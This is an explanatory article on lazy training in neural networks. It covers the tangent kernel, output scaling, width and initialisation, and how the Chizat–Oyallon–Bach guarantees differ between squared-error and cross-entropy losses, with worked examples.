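# Lazy training and the loss function: why squared error and cross-entropy differ in keeping a network near its initialisation

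## What does it mean for a network to stay near its initialisation?

In lazy training, a neural network fits its training data while its parameters stay very close to their random initial values. The network then behaves almost exactly like a simpler model that is linear in its parameters, so mathematicians can work out how its training will go. But it develops no new internal representation of its data, and learning such representations seems to account for much of the strength of deep learning. Whether a network trains lazily depends on its width, the scale of its output, the length of training and, apparently, the loss function, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise.

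### Parameters, losses and gradient flow

A neural network is a function f(w, x) that turns an input x, such as the pixels of an image, into one or more numbers. The vector w collects its adjustable numbers, the parameters. A network with one hidden layer has the form

f(w, x) = Σᵣ aᵣ σ(bᵣ · x), with r running from 1 to m.

Each of the m hidden units, or neurons, computes a weighted sum of the input, bᵣ · x, and passes it through a fixed non-linear function σ. The network's output is the sum of the results, weighted by aᵣ. A common σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each neuron is either on or off for a given input. The layer's width is m, and deeper networks stack several such layers.

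A network's initialisation, written w₀, is the set of weights it has before training. Practitioners draw these weights at random, usually from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, because if all the neurons of a layer began with identical weights, they would receive identical updates and stay identical.

From w₀, gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and takes a small step downhill. Theorists mostly study the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, in which the parameters follow a smooth path:

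dw/dt = −∇L(w(t)), starting from w(0) = w₀.

Here L is the total loss over the training examples. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) warn in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that continuous-time dynamics need not correspond to a practical algorithm, but add that ordinary gradient descent often approximates them well when its steps are reasonably small.

Two losses matter here. Squared error (MSE) is the usual choice for regression, where the target y is a number or a vector of numbers:

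ℓ(f, y) = ½ ‖f − y‖².

The derivative of the squared error ½(f − y)² with respect to the network's output f is f − y, where y is the target. The gradient for each example is therefore proportional to the remaining error, and it is zero when the output equals the target.

Cross-entropy is the usual choice for classification, where the target is one of q classes. The network produces q numbers o₁, …, o_q, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, pₖ = exp(oₖ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class c:

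ℓ = −log p_c = log Σⱼ exp(oⱼ) − o_c.

Suppose there are three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.41. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the slope with respect to each logit as the predicted probability minus the true one, so the slopes here are about −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. A gradient descent step on the logits raises the correct one and lowers the other two.

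With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the network needs only one output f, and cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f)). Both squared error and cross-entropy push the output according to the difference between prediction and target. Under cross-entropy, however, the prediction is a probability, which cannot reach 1 with finite logits.

### The linearised model, with one neuron

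Any smooth function looks straight from close enough. For a network, the first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around w₀ is

f̄(w, x) = f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. This is the linearised model. It is linear in w, but it can still be a very complicated function of x, because the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) depends on x through the whole network.

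A single ReLU neuron is enough to see when the approximation works. Let f = a · max(bx, 0), with an input weight b and an output weight a, and let both start at 1. For the input x = 1 the output is 1. The slope with respect to each weight is also 1, so the linearised model gives 1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1). Now move both weights by the same amount:

| Change in each weight | True output | Linearised output |
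|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 1.0201 | 1.02 |
| +0.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 |
| +1 | 4 | 3 |
| −2 | 0 | −3 |

For small moves the two columns nearly agree, and a move ten times shorter makes the error a hundred times smaller. More generally, Misiakiewicz and Montanari bound the error by a constant times the squared distance from w₀, where the constant measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The approximation fails for large moves. At +1 the two weights multiply each other, which a linear formula cannot reproduce. At −2 the input weight has become negative and the neuron has switched off, so the true output is zero while the linear approximation keeps falling.

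### The tangent kernel

How does a training step taken for one example alter the output for another? To first order the answer is the inner product of the two parameter gradients,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′),

known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If two inputs have similar gradients, training on one moves the output for the other. In the example above, K(1, 1) equals a² + b² while the neuron is on. It starts at 2, rises to 2.42 after a change of +0.1 and to 8 after a change of +1, and drops to 0 once the neuron switches off. A kernel that hardly changes is thus another sign that the linear picture holds.

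Write uᵢ for a single-output network's output on training example i. By the chain rule, gradient flow gives

duᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ℓ′(uⱼ),

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The architecture and the parameters enter through K, and the loss enters directly through ℓ′. In general K itself changes as the parameters move, and this makes the equation hard. In the linearised model K is frozen at its initial value, and under squared error Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, write down the whole course of training. With the learning rate set to 1 it is

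u(t) = y + exp(−Kt) (u(0) − y).

With squared error and a frozen kernel, the initial error splits into independent components, and each decays exponentially at a fixed rate given by an eigenvalue of the matrix K. Cross-entropy with a frozen kernel is also a convex problem, so any local minimum is global, but its training equation has no such simple solution because the softmax is not linear.

Freezing K also means that, for any loss, the change in the output at a new input x is a weighted sum Σⱼ cⱼ K(x, xⱼ) over the training examples. Predictors of this form are kernel methods, which compare a new input with the stored examples using a fixed measure of similarity and combine the results. Statisticians understood these methods long before deep learning, so a theorist who can show that a network stays near its linearised model can use their results, including predictions of the error on unseen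 data.

### Lazy training and feature learning

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named the lazy training regime in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They compare the training paths of a network and its linearised model, both starting from w₀. The paths always lie close together at the beginning, and training is lazy if they remain close until the algorithm stops. The same network may therefore be lazy if training stops early but not if it continues.

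Other papers define the regime by distance alone. For networks with one hidden layer of width m, *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) requires every neuron's weight vector to stay within 1/√m of its initial value. Small movement matters because it keeps the linearisation accurate. How small it must be depends on how quickly the network's gradient changes near w₀, so a given distance means little without knowing the model.

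Lazy training does not learn new features, which is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer. The linearised model adds to the initial output a linear combination of two kinds of function of the input, σ(bᵣ · x) and aᵣ σ′(bᵣ · x) x, with aᵣ and bᵣ held at their random starting values. These functions are the features, and training changes only their coefficients. In feature learning, also called the rich regime, the parameters move enough to change what the hidden units respond to, and the linearised model is no longer accurate. Researchers still dispute the exact definition of feature learning, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that all agree the hidden activations for a given input must at least change from their initial values.

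Simon and colleagues illustrate the contrast by reproducing an experiment of Chizat and colleagues. A student network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a teacher network with three, on two-dimensional inputs. When the student's output is multiplied by 0.1, its weight vectors grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. When the output is multiplied by 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. (The next section explains why a large multiplier has this effect.) Karkada's *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) shows that, for wide but finite networks, these two cases are ends of a continuous scale, so any real network is lazy or rich only to some degree.

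The difference between lazy and rich training matters most on inputs unlike those in the training set. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports networks trained on exclusive-or, a task in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two conditions holds, with one region of the inputs held out. Only the rich networks answered correctly in that region. The lazy ones had spread the inputs over nearly perpendicular random directions, so what they learned about one region carried over poorly to another. This is a toy problem, but lazy training is also relevant in practice. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training an already trained model further on a narrower task, is close to linear in the parameters.

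### The wide-network results of 2018

The idea came from attempts to explain why gradient descent fits very large networks so easily. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (June 2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the tangent kernel of a randomly initialised network stops depending on the random draw and stays constant during training. Their theorem covers a finite training time over which the total push from the loss remains bounded, a condition they checked for squared error. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (October 2018), Du, Poczós and colleagues proved a similar result at finite width, for squared error and one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. If the layer is wide enough, gradient descent drives the training loss to zero, and no weight vector moves further than a distance proportional to 1/√m. In December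 2018, Chizat and colleagues argued that the root cause was an implicit choice of scale rather than width, and that this choice could make almost any differentiable model lazy.

The network studied by Du and colleagues multiplies the sum over its m neurons by 1/√m. If each neuron moves by about 1/√m, it changes the output by about 1/m, and the m changes together can add up to order one. The network can therefore fit its targets while each neuron moves only slightly. The kernel also changes little. When only the hidden weights are trained, it depends on the parameters only through which neurons are on for which inputs, and a neuron that moves a distance R can switch on or off for an input only if it started within R of its switching point. For standard Gaussian weights and inputs of length one, the probability of starting that close is at most about 0.8R, so movements of 0.01 can flip fewer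 than one neuron in a hundred for any given input.

These guarantees require enormous widths. Du and colleagues' result requires m to grow with the sixth power of the number of training examples, which for a thousand examples means 10¹⁸ neurons before counting other factors. Experiments suggest that far smaller networks can come close to the lazy limit, though not reliably. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, and found that the relative change in the first and last layers' weights shrank as one over the square root of the width, and in the middle layers faster still. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025), networks of width 10,000 trained on simulated data made errors about three times as large as kernel regression with the corresponding tangent kernels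 (0.207 against 0.063 with one hidden layer). The errors alone do not show which assumption failed, because the theory also assumes unlimited training time, and the networks were trained for only a few thousand passes through the data.

Most of this early work used squared error. Du and colleagues pointed out that a cross-entropy result from the same year, by Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang, needed ever wider networks as the target loss became smaller. But Lee and colleagues described wide networks as equivalent to linear models whatever the loss. Chizat and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds for all time under squared error, but the one that applies to cross-entropy holds only up to a time fixed in advance. Some later authors concluded that networks trained with cross-entropy leave the lazy regime more easily. Research on the question continues, and *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*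 (2026) gives conditions under which wide networks stay lazy with classification losses.

Does cross-entropy itself make a network move away from its initialisation more readily than squared error does? If so, how much of the difference comes from the loss, and how much from when training stops and other training settings?

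## Why does a large output scale keep a model near its initialisation?

When a model's output is multiplied by a large constant, a tiny change in its parameters can be enough to reach its targets, and over such a short distance it behaves almost like its linearised model. Chizat and colleagues quantified this with a number, κ (kappa), which depends only on the model, its initialisation and the targets. When κ is much smaller than 1, training under squared error is lazy.

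### Comparing two changes after one step

Let h(w) be the list of the network's outputs on all the training examples when its parameters are w, and let y* be the list of targets. The derivative Dh(w) is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every parameter. The second derivative D²h(w), or curvature, measures how fast those slopes change as the parameters move. Double bars denote size, which for the two derivatives means the most they can stretch a vector of length one. The tangent kernel on the training examples equals Dh times its transpose, so if Dh hardly changes, neither does the kernel.

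Gradient descent with a small step size η moves the parameters from w₀ to w₀ − η∇L(w₀). The loss falls by about η‖∇L‖², which as a fraction of its starting value is

η ‖∇L(w₀)‖² / L(w₀).

The parameters have moved a distance η‖∇L‖, so the slopes have changed by at most that distance times the curvature. As a fraction of their starting size, this is

η ‖∇L(w₀)‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖.

Training is lazy if the loss drops substantially while the slopes stay almost the same, so the first fraction must be much larger than the second. The step size and one factor of ‖∇L‖ cancel, which leaves

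‖∇L(w₀)‖ / L(w₀) ≫ ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖.

Up to this point the argument holds for any smooth loss. Squared error enters in the next step. There L = ½‖h − y*‖², and the size of its gradient is roughly ‖Dh‖ · ‖h − y*‖. The left side becomes 2‖Dh‖ / ‖h − y*‖, and without the factor of 2 the condition reads

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1.

The initial error divided by the slope, ‖h − y*‖ / ‖Dh‖, is roughly the distance the parameters must move to fit the data. The ratio ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖ is the fraction by which the slopes change per unit of distance. Their product κ therefore estimates the fraction by which the slopes will have changed by the time the network fits its targets.

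This estimate can be too optimistic. The gradient is as large as ‖Dh‖ · ‖h − y*‖ only if the error points in the direction the network learns fastest. Otherwise, the parameters must move further. Misiakiewicz and Montanari derive a condition of the same form that accounts for this. They multiply the curvature by the distance to the nearest solution of the linearised model, divide by the slope in the weakest direction, and require the result to be at most ¼. If this holds, an exact fit to the data exists close to the linearised model's solution.

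Training can also be lazy when κ is large, because κ includes curvature in every direction, even those in which the parameters never move. For example, suppose the model is h = u − 100v², with u and v both starting at 0 and a target of 1. Its initial slope is 1 and its curvature is 200, so κ is 200. But the slope with respect to v is zero at the start, so gradient flow changes only u, and h is exactly linear in u. A small κ is therefore sufficient but not necessary for laziness under squared error.

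### Multiplying the output by α

Now replace h by αh. The slopes and the curvature each grow by a factor of α, but κ divides by the square of the slopes, so

κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖².

If the initial output αh(w₀) stays bounded, κ falls in proportion to 1/α because the parameters need to move only about 1/α as far. The linearisation error grows with the square of that distance, so even after multiplication by α it is only of order 1/α.

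A very small model shows the effect. Take the single neuron from the previous section, with input 1, and subtract a second neuron that starts as its exact copy:

h = p₁ · max(p₂, 0) − q₁ · max(q₂, 0).

All four weights start at 1, so the initial output is 0. The slopes are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which gives ‖Dh‖² = 4, and the curvature is 1. With a target of 4, κ = 1/α. Gradient flow has an exact solution here, in which p₁ and p₂ keep a common value p, and q₁ and q₂ keep a common value q. The product pq stays at 1, and p² − q² rises to 4/α.

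| α | κ | Final p and q | Final p and q, linearised model | Relative change in the slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.058 and 0.486 | 2 and 0 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.104 and 0.905 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.010 and 0.990 | 1.01 and 0.99 | 1% |

All three models fit the target perfectly. At α = 1 the weights end up far from their initial values, and the linearised model wrongly predicts that the second neuron shrinks to zero. At α = 100 the linearised model agrees with the trained network to three decimal places, and κ predicts the change in the slopes almost exactly.

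A larger α also speeds up training, since the tangent kernel of αh is α² times that of h. At α = 100 the output would move 10,000 times as fast as at α = 1. Chizat and colleagues therefore divide the loss by α², which makes the training times comparable without changing the minimisers.

Under cross-entropy, the formula for κ no longer applies, because no finite output minimises the loss and so there is no y* from which to measure the error, but the more general inequality still applies. If the initial output is zero, the logistic loss starts at log 2 per example, about 0.69, whatever the value of α, while its gradient with respect to the parameters grows in proportion to α. The ratio of curvature to slope does not depend on α. So after the first step, a large output scale favours laziness as much under cross-entropy as under squared error, and any difference between the two losses must arise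 later in training.

### Why the initial output must be near zero

The argument above requires αh(w₀) to stay bounded as α grows, which fails if h(w₀) is fixed and non-zero. If we remove the second neuron from the example, the initial output is α instead of 0, and κ = |α − 4| / 2α. This is 1.5 at α = 1, 0.3 at α = 10 and 0.48 at α = 100, and it approaches ½ as α grows further. κ does not shrink to 0 because a larger α also increases the initial error. At α = 100, the initial output is 100 and the target is 4, so both weights must fall from 1 to 0.2 to fit the target.

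Chizat and colleagues make the initial output zero in two ways. In a symmetrised initialisation, half of the neurons get random weights and the other half are copies with the sign of the output weight reversed, as in the example. The two halves cancel at first, but they receive different updates during training and stop cancelling. The second method subtracts the initial function, training h(w) − h(w₀) in place of h(w). This leaves the slopes at w₀ unchanged and works for any architecture, but every prediction also requires running a frozen copy of the initial network. Setting all the weights to zero would also give a zero output, but in a network with two or more layers of weights and no biases, every slope would be zero too, so gradient descent could not leave that point.

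A zero initial output can also improve accuracy. A lazy network learns a correction to its initial function, and part of that random function remains away from the training examples. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) shows that, for squared error in the kernel regime, the average test error is the error of the same kernel method starting from zero, plus the error the method would make if it learned the random initial function from its values at the training inputs. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) likewise reports that mirrored initialisation does better than standard initialisation in practice.

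### Large initial weights

Practitioners rarely multiply a network's output by an explicit constant, but in many networks large initial weights have the same effect. A ReLU network with L layers of weights and no bias terms is L-homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a > 0 multiplies its output by a^L. This multiplies its slopes by a^(L−1) and its curvature by a^(L−2), so the ratio ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖² shrinks by a factor of a^L. Doubling the initial weights of a three-layer network is therefore equivalent to setting α = 8, and the initial output must still stay bounded.

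Scaling up a network's output is exactly equivalent to scaling up its initial weights if the learning rate changes as well. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) compare a network whose output is multiplied by a^D with one whose initial weights are a times as large and whose learning rate is a² times as large. They prove that the second network's weights remain exactly a times the first's at every step, and that the two always make the same predictions. The proof does not depend on the form of the loss, so the equivalence also holds under cross-entropy.

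The initial scale also decides which solution training finds when many fit the data. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out under squared error for a model that is linear in its inputs, with each coefficient written as a difference of two squares:

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², with every uᵢ and vᵢ starting at a.

The pair of neurons above is the case of a single input. With more inputs than training examples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit perfectly. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, whenever gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it is the one that minimises

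a² Σᵢ q(βᵢ / a²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

The function q behaves like z²/4 for small z and like |z| log |z| for large z. When a is large, training therefore finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is the kernel solution. As a approaches zero, it finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values instead. For example, if the only constraint from the data is β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, a large initialisation leads to (0.4, 0.8), which uses both inputs, and a very small one leads to nearly (0, 1), which gives the first input almost no weight.

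The sparse solution needs far fewer examples when few inputs matter. If 5 inputs out of 1,000 are relevant, it needs on the order of 5 × log 1,000 ≈ 35 examples, while the kernel solution needs on the order of 1,000. But in the model above, the sparse solution can require an exponentially small a, whereas a moderately large a is enough to come close to the kernel solution. With third or higher powers in place of squares, a only needs to be polynomially small. Tiny initial weights also slow training, because the network starts close to the point where all its slopes are zero.

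Woodworth and colleagues found a similar transition in ReLU networks with two, three and five layers, trained with squared error on ten points until the loss was below 10⁻⁹. At the standard initialisation, the networks were on the verge of the kernel regime and did well on test data. But the best scale may be smaller than the standard one. Yeom and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For one network, reducing the output multiplier from 1 to 1/16 raised the best test accuracy from 53.57% to 59.76%, and even smaller multipliers lowered it.

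### Width, and the choice between 1/√m and 1/m

The third way to make κ small is to widen the network. Consider a sum over m neurons with a prefactor that may depend on the width,

h = α(m) Σᵢ φ(θᵢ), with i running from 1 to m,

where θᵢ holds the weights of neuron i, drawn independently so that φ(θᵢ) is zero on average. The three ingredients of κ scale differently:

- The initial output is a sum of m random terms that largely cancel, so its size is about α(m)√m.
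- The squared slopes add up over the neurons, so ‖Dh‖² is about α(m)² m.
- Each neuron's second derivative involves only its own weights, so the curvatures do not add up, and ‖D²h‖ is at most about α(m).

Putting these together, Chizat and colleagues bound the average value of κ by a constant times

1/√m + 1/(m α(m)).

The network therefore becomes lazy as m grows whenever m α(m) tends to infinity. The initial output does not have to be close to zero, because the random cancellation keeps it small compared with m α(m).

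With the prefactor 1/√m, which the 2018 papers on wide networks used, m α(m) equals √m, so κ vanishes as the width m grows. With 1/m, m α(m) equals 1 at every width, and κ does not vanish. At a width of 10,000, the bound on κ is about 0.02 with 1/√m and about 1 with 1/m, ignoring constants. Each neuron needs to move only slightly with 1/√m, as in the network of Du and colleagues, but with 1/m it must move by an amount that does not shrink with the width. The infinite-width limit with 1/m, called the mean-field limit, describes the neurons as a moving distribution governed by a partial differential equation, and the network learns features.

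Chizat and colleagues compared the two prefactors on inputs with 100 dimensions, using targets generated by a network with three neurons. As they widened the trained network, its test error stayed near zero with 1/m, but the network generalised poorly with 1/√m. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) classifies such choices by how much the input weights change relative to their initial size as the width grows. This relative change tends to zero with 1/√m and stays finite with 1/m. With much smaller prefactors it grows without limit, and the active neurons gather in a few directions. Xavier initialisation, a common default that sets the size of each layer's random weights from the widths on either side of it, has the same position in the phase diagram as 1/m if the number of inputs is fixed, so width alone does not determine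 the regime even among standard initialisations.

For deeper networks, Chizat and colleagues thought there was little choice about the size of the initial weights, because the gradients explode or vanish unless independent random weights have one particular size. Later work, recounted by Simon and colleagues, avoided this problem by shrinking only the final layer's weights by the extra factor. The initial output then vanishes in the limit, but each training step can still change it by a finite amount. A similar choice arises with depth in residual networks, where each of the L layers adds a correction to a running sum. According to *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026), Chizat has shown that if these corrections shrink more slowly than 1/L but faster than 1/√L, each layer becomes linear in its own parameters, although the hidden representations can still change.

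### Scale or over-parameterisation?

The examples above support the claim by Chizat and colleagues that laziness comes from scale, not from over-parameterisation (having many more parameters than training examples). Over-parameterisation is not sufficient for laziness, because a network with prefactor 1/m learns features at any width. Large size is not necessary either, since a model with four weights is lazy at α = 100.

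Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, argue that scale does not explain the constant kernel that Jacot and colleagues first found in wide networks. They split κ into two factors, the initial error A = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ and the curvature ratio B = ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖². Multiplying the output by α has the same effect on κ as shrinking the targets to y*/α, which makes A small. The targets are not shrunk when training a wide network with prefactor 1/√m. Its initial output and error are both of order one, and κ is small because B is small. For example, in a network with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and a one-dimensional input, the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal with entries of order 1/√m, while the norm of the gradient stays of order one.

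Liu and colleagues also dispute that the parameters of a wide network stay close to w₀. Each weight moves by about 1/√m, but there are so many weights that the total Euclidean distance does not shrink as the width grows. It cannot shrink, because the parameters must move at least the initial error divided by the largest slope. Such a network is close to linear throughout a ball of fixed radius around w₀, whereas a rescaled model uses only a tiny neighbourhood. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud (2025) reports a similar experimental result for hidden activations, where the change in each neuron vanishes as the width grows but the combined size of the changes does not.

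Widening a network does not always flatten the curvature. Liu and colleagues show that applying a non-linear function to the final output, or including one narrow layer in the middle, keeps the tangent kernel from becoming constant even if each weight barely moves. Woodworth and colleagues find that both width and output scale matter. In their model, which multiplies two matrices with inner width k, the regime depends on σ√k, where σ is the size of the initial output. A wide model can thus be in the kernel regime even when its initial output is close to zero. When they filled in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 matrix from 60 known ones, the switch between regimes occurred near σ√k = 1.

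Chizat and colleagues are therefore right about rescaling, but in the standard wide network much of the effect comes from the width, which reduces the curvature. B depends only on the model and its initialisation, so switching from squared error to cross-entropy does not change it. The loss does determine how far the parameters have to move, and a network that is nearly linear within a certain radius of w₀ stays lazy only if training stops before the parameters leave that radius.

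## What do the lazy-training theorems require of the loss?

The theorems of Chizat and colleagues depend on the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as the outputs change. If the curvature has an upper limit, a large enough output scale keeps a model lazy up to any time fixed in advance. The guarantees without a time limit also require the curvature to stay above some positive number. Squared error meets both conditions, while cross-entropy meets only the first.

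### The scaled objective under each loss

Let R be the loss as a function of the outputs on the whole training set. Chizat and colleagues study gradient flow on

F_α(w) = (1/α²) · R(αh(w)).

Write z = αh(w) for the scaled outputs and K(w) for the tangent kernel of the unscaled model h. The chain rule gives

dw/dt = −(1/α) Dh(w)ᵀ ∇R(z) and dz/dt = −K(w) ∇R(z).

The factor 1/α² makes training times comparable across values of α, because α then affects the second equation only through the slow change of K. The first equation still contains α, so the parameters move more slowly when α is larger.

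The factor 1/α² only rescales time. The *Deep learning theory lecture notes* leave it out, but this doesn't reduce the number of gradient descent steps, because the step size must then be α² times smaller.

The same rescaling of time works for cross-entropy. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) multiplied the logits of classifiers by a constant β, which plays the role of α. When they plotted the learning curves against time multiplied by β², the early parts of the curves coincided, and the curves with the largest β followed the linearised model longest. They calculated that, in this rescaled time, the time until changes in the kernel begin to matter grows in proportion to β. But they computed it from the network's state at initialisation, so it describes only early training.

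Under squared error, the scaled objective simplifies to

(1/α²) · ½‖αh − y*‖² = ½‖h − y*/α‖².

Multiplying the output by α is thus the same as dividing the targets by α. With α = 100 and a target of 4, the unscaled output only has to reach 0.04. It also has to stop there, because the loss rises if the output goes past 0.04.

Logistic loss has no target to shrink. For an example with label +1, the scaled objective is (1/α²) log(1 + exp(−αh)), and its slope with respect to h has size

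(1/α) / (1 + exp(αh)).

The slope of the logistic loss is 1/(2α) at h = 0, and it falls to 1.3% of that value at h = 5/α and to 0.009% at h = 10/α. At α = 100, an example that the unscaled model classifies correctly with a margin of 0.05 has almost no further effect on the parameters. So a large α brings the flat part of the loss close to the starting point, much as it brings the target close under squared error. But the slope never reaches zero, so a larger output always lowers the loss a little further.

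A model with one weight, h = w, shows what this means over time. Under squared error with a target of 5, the remaining error is 5e^(−t), which is about 0.0002 at t = 10. Under logistic loss, gradient flow from z = 0 satisfies

z + e^z = 1 + t.

The output reaches 5 at about t = 152 and 10 at about t = 22,035, and it eventually passes every finite value. The weight's distance from its starting point is z/α, so it grows like (log t)/α and has no upper limit.

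### Laziness up to a fixed time

Theorem 2.2 covers almost any loss. It requires a zero initial output, a model whose slopes change without jumps, and a loss whose gradient is Lipschitz, which for a twice-differentiable loss means that its curvature never exceeds some number M. The loss need not even be convex. Fix a training time T and let α grow. Then, at every moment up to T,

- the parameters are within order 1/α of w₀,
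- they are within order 1/α² of the linearised model's parameters, and
- the outputs of the two models differ by order 1/α.

The bound on the parameters also makes the two models agree on inputs outside the training set. A ReLU network does not strictly qualify, because its slopes jump whenever a neuron switches on or off. Chizat and colleagues leave that difficulty to other work.

The proof begins with the distance travelled. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the square of the parameters' speed, so the squared speed, added up over training, cannot exceed the initial loss R(0)/α². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into

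‖w(T) − w₀‖ ≤ √(T · R(0)) / α.

This bound holds for any non-negative loss. For logistic loss averaged over the examples, R(0) is about 0.69, so with α = 100 the parameters can move at most 0.083 by time 100.

Next comes Δ, the gap between the outputs of the network and those of its linearised model. It satisfies

dΔ/dt ≤ C₁/α + C₂Δ.

The term C₁/α arises because the kernel has changed slightly, and C₂Δ arises because the loss gives different gradients to two models with different outputs. Solving the inequality gives Δ ≤ (C₁/(αC₂)) (exp(C₂T) − 1), so the bound grows exponentially with T. Keeping the bound fixed as T increases would require α to grow exponentially too.

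For squared error, Theorem 2.3 replaces the exponential with a square. Let K be the number of gradient descent steps that correspond to time T when each step has the natural size for the problem. As a fraction of the initial error, the gap between the two models is then at most

K² κ,

where κ is the quantity from the previous section, computed with the largest slope and curvature in a ball around w₀. For κ = 0.0001, the gap is at most 1% after 10 steps, but after 100 steps the bound has reached 100% and says nothing useful. The square appears because the parameters' distance from w₀ grows at most in proportion to time, the error in the kernel grows with it, and the gap accumulates that error. The bound does not depend on how slowly the model learns its hardest directions. Chizat and colleagues therefore consider it informative for large problems, where training usually stops long before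 convergence.

The exponential in Theorem 2.2 arises because the proof allows for losses that push the two models further apart once they differ. A convex loss instead pulls them together, when the gap is measured in a way that accounts for the kernel. Chizat and colleagues use such a measure to prove Theorem 2.4, and this step needs only convexity and an invertible initial kernel. Cross-entropy is convex and has a bounded gradient, so the same reasoning gives a gap of order T²/α, as long as the parameters remain where the model's slopes and curvature are bounded. Over a fixed time, the gap for cross-entropy therefore does not have to be exponentially larger than the gap for squared error.

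Chizat and colleagues wrote that the original note of December 2018 did not contain the finite-time theorems, so its guarantees covered only strongly convex losses.

### Laziness for all time

A loss is m-strongly convex if, at every point and in every direction, it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola (m/2)z². Such a loss has exactly one minimiser, y*, which is finite. Squared error has curvature 1 everywhere, so the lower limit m and upper limit M on its curvature are both 1.

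Theorem 2.4 assumes a strongly convex loss and an over-parameterised model, in the sense that small parameter changes can move the training outputs in any direction. Let σ be the size of the slopes in the weakest of these directions (the smallest singular value of Dh(w₀)), and let Lip(Dh) be the fastest rate at which the slopes change. Define

C₀ = σ³ / (32 · (M/m)^(3/2) · ‖Dh(w₀)‖ · Lip(Dh)).

If the initial output is no larger than C₀ and α exceeds ‖y*‖/C₀, the outputs converge to y* with an error that shrinks at least as fast as exp(−mσ²t/4). If the initial output is zero, the parameters stay within order 1/α of w₀ throughout training, and the outputs stay within order 1/α of those of the linearised model.

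The proof must show that the parameters stay in a region where the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is bounded away from zero. Chizat and colleagues use the ball around w₀ of radius σ/(2 Lip(Dh)), where σ is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian Dh at w₀. Inside this ball the smallest singular value of Dh is at least σ/2, so the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is at least σ²/4.

Strong convexity now links the slope of the loss to its height:

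‖∇R(z)‖² ≥ 2m (R(z) − R(y*)).

The loss can therefore be nearly flat only near its minimum. Gradient flow reduces the loss at a rate of at least (σ²/4)‖∇R‖², which by this inequality is at least (mσ²/2) times the excess loss. The excess loss then decays exponentially, and so does the distance from z to y*.

The parameters' speed is at most (2M/α) · ‖Dh(w₀)‖ · ‖z − y*‖, so it decays exponentially too. An exponentially decaying speed adds up to a finite distance even over infinite time:

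total distance ≤ 8 (M/m)^(3/2) · ‖Dh(w₀)‖ · ‖z(0) − y*‖ / (ασ²).

A large enough α makes this bound on the distance travelled smaller than the radius of the ball. To reach the edge, the parameters would have to travel the full radius while still inside the ball, where the bound holds. So they never reach the edge, and the exponential decay continues forever.

The theorem's bounds are conservative for the four-weight model from the previous section. The model's slopes have size 2 and its curvature is 1, so C₀ = 1/8, and with a target of 4 the theorem requires α > 32. But the slopes changed by only 10% at α = 10. At α = 100, the formula limits the total distance the weights can travel to 0.16, and they travelled about 0.02.

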